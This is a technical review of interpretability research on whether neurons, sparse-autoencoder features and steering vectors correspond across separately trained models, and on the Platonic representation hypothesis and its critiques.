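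He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements while keeping its size and data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new model's last layer are easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories rather than combinations of unrelated things. For example, a smaller version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons.

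For language models, Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calling each a pole. His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes many apparently mixed neurons to a concept growing during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

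Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on judgements about how many weak activations to include and what counts as a single job. A generous enough account of growth could connect almost any two concepts, so it would help to test a neuron's description by having people or models use it to predict unseen activations.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made such predictions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose small networks are called experts. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the model's neurons, and a second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because knowing the general topic might often be enough.

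Simulating a neuron is harder. Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to estimate a neuron's strong activations token by token, then replaced the real values with the estimates. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They also traced which earlier and later components each neuron interacts with and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They concede that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

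These results mainly concern strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero at each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The set of strong neurons changes from token to token, so the small increase does not mean that 92.2% of neurons are useless.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model is recalling the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires didn't mention the name, so studying only a neuron's inputs can miss a simple function. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they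 sampled.

### What the critics dispute

Newsroom America's report on Cammarata's essay cites two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. The companion study partly addresses Potts's objection by adding measurements. Hilton's objection is harder to address, because labelling every neuron would not explain how thousands of them work together to produce an answer.

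In a more detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. The experiment also left untouched an extra expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

inneratom-ai then measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models has to keep at each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore involve far more neurons in a large model, even if each one were easy to describe.

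The critique also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that decides which tokens each expert receives. Neurons in an expert that receives mostly code will seem to specialise in code. The critique has not applied this check to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and it has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

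### Can a neuron be readable but not shared?

Dravid and colleagues find that most neurons are neither shared nor selective, while Cammarata finds that most have one main function. They disagree partly because they measure different things. In language models, Dravid and colleagues call a neuron selective if its output favours a few tokens. A neuron that detects a legal argument and passes this information to later neurons might favour no particular token but still have a clear function.

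Their results for vision models are harder to reconcile with Cammarata's, because they judge a neuron by the images that activate it, much as Cammarata does. But the two studied different networks and may have had different standards for what counts as one feature. Those standards matter in the JavaScript experiment, where the unshared neuron was nearly useless for isolating JavaScript because it responded to web programming more broadly. Researchers might disagree about whether that neuron mixes several languages or represents a single feature.

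Weak activations can also hide a match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron in each of two models rises by 10 whenever "Colorado" appears, which is once in every 1,000 tokens. Otherwise their activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The shared response contributes a variance of about 10²/1,000 = 0.1, and the unrelated activity contributes 1, so the correlation is

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09.

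Both neurons have the same main function, but their correlation is far below 0.5. If the unrelated activity had a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation would be about 0.91. The nearest-neighbour test could still match the original, noisier pair, but only if no other neuron correlated more strongly with either of them.

Even a perfect measure would probably leave many readable neurons without a match. If one network has a single neuron for cars and another has separate neurons for taxis, trucks and sports cars, all four are easy to understand, but at most one pair can match. Cammarata's experiments suggest that networks of different sizes divide concepts in this way. Two networks of the same size might also divide them differently. Two models could also each have a neuron that adds "John" but fires in different contexts, and a method that compares only activations might fail to match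 them.

This offers another explanation for the power law. The capacity model assumes that unshared neurons are mixtures, but they might instead represent narrower concepts that each network divides up in its own way. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives some reason to doubt the model's assumption. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, the measured trend would still hold but would need a different explanation.

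A model probably needs its unshared neurons, whatever they represent. The largest Gemma 3 model needs more than a fifth of its neurons at each token to stay close to its normal performance, while two Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds share only about a twentieth of theirs. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different model families, but it suggests that much of a large model's computation takes place in neurons with no close match in other models.

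Researchers could settle the disagreement by describing the neurons of two models that differ only in their random seed, with the same procedure and without telling the describer which neurons match. If unmatched neurons are as easy to describe and simulate as matched ones, then whether a neuron is shared is a poor guide to whether it is readable. Researchers could also test whether a description written for a neuron in one model predicts the activations of any neuron, or small group of neurons, in the other. If descriptions predict the activations of groups but not of single neurons, that would suggest that the models represent similar concepts but divide them among neurons differently.

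Few of the labels written for one model's neurons are likely to be reusable in a model trained from scratch. Labels are easier to reuse in fine-tuned versions of the same model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in their base versions and found that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining. For a separately trained model, having agents write new descriptions may be easier than looking for the old neurons.

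## Can features and steering directions found in one model be used in another?

Models often represent a feature as a direction spread over many neurons, so two models may share features even when few of their neurons match. But a tool built on one model may not work on another that has the same features. For example, a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making it answer in French. A vector taken from one model may do nothing useful in another, even if both have a feature that is active on French text, because the two models may represent French in different directions.

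### Two dictionaries for one model

Features for such comparisons usually come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so it matters how much SAE features vary when the model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

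The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs features across SAEs one to one and makes the pairs as similar as possible on average. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine of at least 0.7 in both runs.

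Only 42% of the features were shared, and for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Training more SAEs helped slowly. With nine, about 35% of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features without a counterpart were harder to describe on average, but some were clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses features that a person would recognise as meaningful.

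The overlap also fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on activity agreed more than SAEs that keep only the k largest entries. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty had found over 90% agreement in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

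If SAEs from two different models share 30% of their features, the models may not differ at all, because two SAEs trained on the same model might share no more than that. The figure is hard to interpret without a same-model baseline, which Wang, Ge and colleagues used when they compared Pythia with Mamba.

### Matching the arrangement of features

Two models might also arrange their features in similar ways, even if each feature's direction differs between them. For instance, the features for Monday and Tuesday might be close together in both models and far from the feature for anger. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this on pairs of related models that split text into the same tokens.

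They ran both models on the same text and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. Then they discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top-five tokens in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

For these pairs, they compared the decoder directions with two measures that ignore rotation. The first finds the linear combinations of the two sets of directions that correlate most strongly. Between the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. The second, stricter measure tests whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. It gave only 0.195, although random pairing gave almost zero.

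Groups of features with related meanings often matched well. Features for emotions scored 0.83 on the looser measure between two Pythia models, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. But features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairings, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that corresponding features are also arranged in partly similar ways. We can't infer much from it about the other 80% or so, because the researchers had already discarded pairs without an obvious shared meaning. The match was also weaker between a late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and one of Llama 3.1 8B, where only 7% of the pairs were kept and the looser measure was 0.3.

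### One rotation between two seeds

Someone might also want to reuse an SAE itself. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, trained an SAE on one seed of Pythia-70M and applied it to other seeds, using nine seeds in total. These models are very small, with 71 million parameters, six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Chinchilla, the largest model whose circuits have been discussed so far, is about a thousand times as big.

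McCann scored the SAE by the share of variance it explained:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is an activation vector, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing h̄ every time scores 0. From the third of the six layers onwards, the transferred SAE had a negative average score, so it did worse than a constant guess. The lowest average was −2.11.

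A single rotation repaired most of the damage. To find it, let A and B be tables of the two models' activations on the same text, with one row per token, after subtracting each model's average. We want the orthogonal matrix R, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection, that minimises ‖BR − A‖². Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

1. Expanding the square gives ‖BR‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBᵀA), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so ‖BR‖² = ‖B‖². Only the last term depends on R, and we need to make tr(RᵀM) as large as possible, where M = BᵀA.
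2. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Substituting this gives tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = Σᵢ zᵢᵢσᵢ, where Z = VᵀRᵀU.
4. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives R = UVᵀ.

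For a small example that leaves out the averages, let A have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let B have the same rows after a quarter-turn, (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Then M has the rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. UVᵀ replaces both singular values with 1, so R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying B by R gives A exactly.

After McCann rotated the other seeds' activations in this way, the same SAE explained between 85% and 99% of their variance. One batch of text was enough to fit each rotation.

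The fitted rotations were also very large. The distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place, follows from

‖R − I‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖I‖² − 2 tr(R) = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where d is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero compared with d, so the expected distance is about √(2 · 512) = √1024 = 32. McCann's average was 31.99. The rotations' eigenvalues, which record the angles through which they turn, were also distributed like those of random rotations. McCann concludes that separately trained seeds use coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. That may be right, but neither test is sensitive to which directions a rotation turns, so some rotations with a definite structure would pass both.

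McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and found that their decoders matched closely. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This is puzzling, because a decoder writes to the same space that its encoder reads from. If a random rotation separates two models, it should separate their decoder directions too. In 512 dimensions, even the best of several thousand random candidates would usually have a cosine below 0.25.

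The match probably came from something other than the models' features. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random weights and didn't move far from them. McCann used only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate them, whereas Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on 8 billion. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar worry about a study of Gemma 2, because DeepMind started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different starting weights would test this explanation.

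Explained variance is also a fairly weak test of whether features correspond. In a 104,448-parameter model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations. So a high score after rotation might just mean that the two sets of activations have the same average and covariance.

Checking whether the same feature is active on the same words is more informative. Without the rotation, a Pythia feature's activity in one seed had almost no correlation with its activity in another. With the rotation, the average correlation rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15% to 51% of features had correlations above 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers real correspondence between seeds, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

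McCann then made three steering vectors in one Pythia seed (for positive sentiment, names and large numbers) and added them unchanged to other seeds. They changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence measures only how much the predictions change, not in which direction, so the vectors may simply have disrupted the other models.

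The obvious remedy is to rotate the vectors before adding them. McCann recommends this but reports no test of it, and a later post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists its benefit as a prediction. Rotation may be unnecessary when models share input and output weights. McCann gave several seeds of the bracket model the same fixed input and output weights, and a vector for the depth of nested brackets had nearly the same effect in other seeds as in the seed it came from. This is presumably because the shared output weights forced every seed to represent depth in the same direction.

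### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Instead of training two SAEs and matching them afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose and for comparing layers within a model. For models A and B with activations h_A and h_B on the same text, it computes one list of feature activations and uses it to reconstruct both:

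f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b), ĥ_A = D_A f + b_A, ĥ_B = D_B f + b_B.

Each feature i has one decoder direction for each model, a column dᵢᴬ of D_A and a column dᵢᴮ of D_B. These can point anywhere, so a rotation between the models does no harm. To a crosscoder, a feature is the same in both models if it is active on the same text. Training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

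The lengths of the decoder directions show whether the models share a feature. The ratio

‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

is near 0 if only model A uses the feature, near 1 if only model B does, and near 1/2 if both do. The form of the penalty helps to separate these cases. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A. Giving it length 0.1 in model B as well raises the penalty by 10%, so training will do this only if it noticeably improves the reconstruction of B. If the penalty used the combined length √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005 instead, the extra direction would cost almost nothing, and many features that belong to one model would look slightly shared.

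When Lindsey and colleagues used the method to compare the residual stream before an MLP block with the block's output, the ratios fell cleanly into three groups: features found only before the block, only in its output, and in both. They describe their comparisons between models as very preliminary, and they could not make sense of many of the resulting features.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the features a crosscoder assigns to just one model tend to be active very often and to mix several meanings. A likely reason is that a shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one and so has to be active more often to be worth including. This is a problem because the exclusive features are often the ones researchers most want to understand, for example to learn what fine-tuning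 has added to a model.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Thasarathan and colleagues, extends the idea to a common set of concepts for several vision models. If Z holds the concepts' activations, the reconstruction for model j is

Âⱼ = Z Dⱼ,

where Dⱼ is that model's own decoder. Researchers can also treat snapshots of a single training run as separate models, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does to follow how features emerge and change.

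A joint dictionary is a more direct way to check whether features correspond across models than matching two SAEs. It also gives each shared feature a direction in each model, which researchers could in principle use for steering. But activity on the same text is only a correlation, so they still have to test whether each direction has the expected effect in its own model.

### Moving steering vectors through the vocabulary

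Language models with the same tokenizer share a point of reference because their outputs refer to the same tokens. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used this to move steering vectors between models of different sizes.

In a model's final matrix, each token i has a vector uᵢ, called its unembedding, that determines its logit. Lee and colleagues took these vectors for 100,000 tokens in a source model S and a target model T, and found the matrix W that minimises

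Σᵢ ‖W uᵢˢ − uᵢᵀ‖².

The matrix W does not need to be square, so the models can have residual streams of different sizes. To steer the target model with a vector v from the source model, they added αWv to the target's residual stream, where α sets the strength.

Steering vectors can transfer between models because they often point towards the unembeddings of related words. Suppose v is roughly a weighted sum of the source's unembeddings, Σᵢ cᵢuᵢˢ. Then the mapped vector Wv is roughly the same weighted sum of the target's unembeddings, so it promotes the same words. Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so some of this effect reaches the output even if researchers add the vector at an early layer. For example, after Lee and colleagues moved a vector for preferring immediate rewards from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to the 3-billion-parameter one, the words closest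 to it included "simpler" and "immediate".

They tested seven behaviours in Llama 3, including refusal, sycophancy and a wish to survive, using questions with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. In most cases, the probability of choosing the answer that showed the behaviour rose and fell with α much as it did with the target's own vector. They also transferred vectors for toxic language among four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted them on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Most of the transferred vectors reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own.

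The method depends on token vectors being arranged similarly in the two models. Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing the angles between 20,000 token vectors in each model. The angles matched well within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but poorly among the Gemma 2 models, which Lee and colleagues did not try to steer. Meta made the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning a larger Llama and training them partly on the outputs of larger models, so their similarity is not evidence that independent training runs converge.

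### Stitching two models together

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted their map to the residual stream itself. They paired a small and a large model from the same family and trained two affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

h_large ≈ h_small P↑ + b↑, h_small ≈ h_large P↓ + b↓.

The loss penalised errors in each direction, and any change in the activations after mapping them to the other model and back. To test the map, the researchers ran text through the early layers of one model, applied the map, and fed the result into the later layers of the other.

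Both hybrid models worked, but the GPT-2 hybrid came closer to matching its original models. GPT-2 small followed by the second half of GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 Medium (2.77). Gemma 2 2B followed by Gemma 2 9B had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone. At that loss, the hybrid typically gave the right token about 40% of the probability that Gemma 2 9B did. Chen and colleagues regard the results as support for a weak form of universality, which seems fair for GPT-2 but generous for Gemma.

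The maps also convert an SAE for the small model into one for the large model. The procedure is to map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. If the original SAE computes f = σ(hW_e + b_e) and ĥ = fW_d + b_d, where σ is its activation function, the three steps combine into a new SAE:

f = σ(h P↓W_e + b↓W_e + b_e), ĥ = f W_dP↑ + b_dP↑ + b↑.

Without further training, the new SAE was much worse than the original. The share of variance it failed to explain rose from 21% to 42% in the Gemma pair, from 11% to 39% in the GPT-2 pair and from 17% to 52% in the Pythia pair. Part of the reason is that the larger model's stream has more dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's stream has 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B's has 3,584, so the new SAE can write to at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger stream.

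The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. An SAE for Pythia-160M trained from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than one trained from scratch. This comparison includes the compute used to fit the maps but not the compute used to train the small model's SAE.

Chen and colleagues also transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. Without retraining, the probes performed well above chance on most of eight datasets. The exceptions were identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features fixed both, so the map had preserved the information even though the original probe's weights no longer worked well.

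Steering gave the most uneven results. The researchers made vectors that switch a Gemma 2 model's answers from English to another language, then moved them between the two model sizes. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language for six of the 20 languages.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
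| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly. The Czech vector hardly transferred at all, although both models could be steered into Czech with their own vectors. Oddly, for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the large model's own vector failed while the transferred one worked, which makes an average over all the languages hard to interpret.

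Vectors for a language tended to transfer better when that language was more common in the web text used to fit the maps. That text is mostly English, so a map could be accurate overall and still distort directions that matter only for Czech. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause, because those vectors came from prompts with special chat markers, which the web text didn't contain.

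How well a feature transferred also depended on what kind it was. In GPT-2, features that depend on a sentence's structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that depend on meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that the larger model uses many of its extra dimensions for more specific meanings, so some of its features would have no counterpart in the smaller one.

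### What a fitted map proves

A successful map shows that a simple formula can convert information in one model's activations into the form the other uses. How much this proves depends partly on how flexible the formula is. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't create a similarity that wasn't there. The affine map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B has about 8 million adjustable numbers and can stretch some directions and flatten others to make the two sets of activations agree. A useful control would be to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, the baseline that Heap and colleagues recommend for SAEs.

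Even a rotation that worked perfectly would not show that two models compute a feature in the same way. One model might recognise French from its common short words and the other from its accents, yet both might write the result along a single direction. A map between those directions would transfer the steering vector correctly without showing how either model recognised French. Maps fitted to output vocabularies are especially weak evidence of shared computation, because a vector can succeed by directly making the right words more likely, whatever the later layers would normally do with the concept.

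A better test of shared mechanism is whether the map also preserves a step in the computation. Schiffman tested this for indirect object identification by applying one model's linear rule to another model. A similar test for steering could move a vector from one model into an early layer of another and check whether it activates corresponding features in later layers.

Transfer may have failed for Czech because the two Gemma models represent it differently or because the map was fitted on too little Czech text. Refitting the map with more Czech would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, anyone who moves a probe or steering vector to a new model should test it there on the exact property they care about, since transfer worked for German but failed for Czech.

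## Why might separately trained networks converge?

A map between two models' activations can work well only if both models arrange their inputs in similar ways. The capacity model of shared neurons assumes that separately trained networks prioritize the same features, but doesn't explain why they would. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers the best-known explanation. It argues that networks trained on different data, and for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of the world.

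### Three reasons to converge

The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who know the objects outside only by their shadows. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network trained on either may come to represent the world that produced them. Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

1. **More tasks leave fewer solutions.** Many representations can separate cats from dogs. Fewer can also support naming colours, judging distances and reading signs.
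2. **Larger models can reach the solutions.** If there is a best representation, two small networks may settle for different approximations, while two large ones can both come close to it.
3. **Training favours simple solutions.** A large network could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks prefer simple fits, and that this preference grows with size.

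They also derive what networks would converge to in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best solution makes the similarity between the representations of a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is how often they occur together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, this is log 4. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and text, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real pictures have many possible descriptions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover them.

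### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues check whether inputs have the same neighbours in both. For each input i, they find the k inputs with the most similar representations in model A, do the same in model B, and average the overlap over all n inputs:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

We can compare a vision model and a language model on five captioned photographs, of a wolf, a husky, a poodle, a forest and a sofa, by counting how many of each item's two nearest neighbours (k = 2) are the same in both models. The wolf's neighbours might be the husky and the forest in the vision model, and the husky and the poodle in the language model. One of the two matches, so the wolf scores 1/2. If the other four items score 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the alignment is the average of all five scores, 0.5. Random neighbours would also score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on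 average, so this result is no evidence of similarity.

The measure ignores the order of the neighbours and their exact distances. It also ignores rotation, so two seeds whose activations differed only by a rotation would get a perfect score.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10. For each pair of vision and language models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text generally aligned better with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A picture and its caption therefore shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from a perfect score of 1 is noise or reflects major differences.

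### Centred kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two models' activations on the same inputs, with one row per input, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another way to calculate it is to make a table for each model of how similar every input is to every other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1.

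CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but changes if some directions are stretched more than others. The directions along which activations vary most dominate the score, so two models can score high and still differ in fine detail. CKA also doesn't measure how a layer computed its activations or what later layers do with them.

Its chance level depends on the models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for randomly paired inputs as

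√(d_A · d_B) / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the activations spread. With 1,024 inputs and 50 effective dimensions in each model, chance gives about 0.05. With 500, it gives about 0.49, even if the models have nothing in common.

### Correcting the scores

Larger models usually have more dimensions, so CKA could rise with size for this reason alone. They also have more layers, and a search over more pairs of layers will tend to find a higher maximum. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole search many times, and found the score τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. The corrected version of a score s is

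max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say it refines the original hypothesis "rather than refutes" it.

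Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove a trend. The threshold τ depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right because the trends are fragile. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, skipping the step that trims extreme activations reversed the trend for both CKA and shared neighbours.

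There is some other evidence of global convergence, but it is also mostly local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Larger models generally had more links in common, even after correction, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

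### The choice of pictures

A more serious challenge is that the overlap between a vision model and a language model can shrink when the search covers more pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k still at 10. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make.

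Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models held steady when k was kept at 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region of a larger collection. In their test, each doubling of the collection reduced the typical overlap by about a third between vision and language models, 14% between two vision models and less than 1% between two seeds of Pythia-410M. This explains why scores from collections of different sizes aren't comparable, but it doesn't reconcile the collapse with a strong version of the hypothesis, because identical representations would have the same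 neighbours at every scale.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether stronger models still align better with vision. When they measured strength with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the original trend, and alignment seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to next-word prediction.

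Huh and colleagues expected a limit on alignment between vision and language models, since a caption usually contains less information than a picture. Longer captions did raise alignment. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when alignment was still well below that between two vision models. Missing information therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

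Before these re-tests, Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reported a disagreement about what to study. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis, argued that commonalities explain more than differences. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he said. Alexei Efros, who later co-wrote the study with 15 million pictures, objected that the Wikipedia captions and images contained very similar information by design. Isola's view is a reasonable basis for choosing what to study, but it doesn't help establish how much the models have in common.

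### Data, design, task or world?

Even a well-measured similarity between networks could have several causes, four of which are worth separating. *Reality and Practice* points out that the endpoint of convergence that Huh and colleagues derived is a statistic about which things occur together in the data, so it does not follow that models are approaching a Platonic reality.

Separately trained networks may converge because they learn the same quirks from shared training data. If this is the main cause, alignment should rise and fall with the share of training examples two models have in common, even when their designs and objectives stay fixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found overlap in data and tasks to be a cause of convergence. Many large language models learn from similar collections of web text, so their agreement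 alone can't rule out shared data as the explanation.

Separately trained networks might be alike because they share an architecture, which could make them similar even before they learn anything. Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. That would favour this explanation, but the chance level may be high because these are ordinary CKA scores and the models have more dimensions than the 800 problems used to compare them. Dravid and colleagues also found that untrained networks share very few neurons. There is some evidence that architecture matters after training too. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that the representations of networks trained on the same tasks clustered by architecture.

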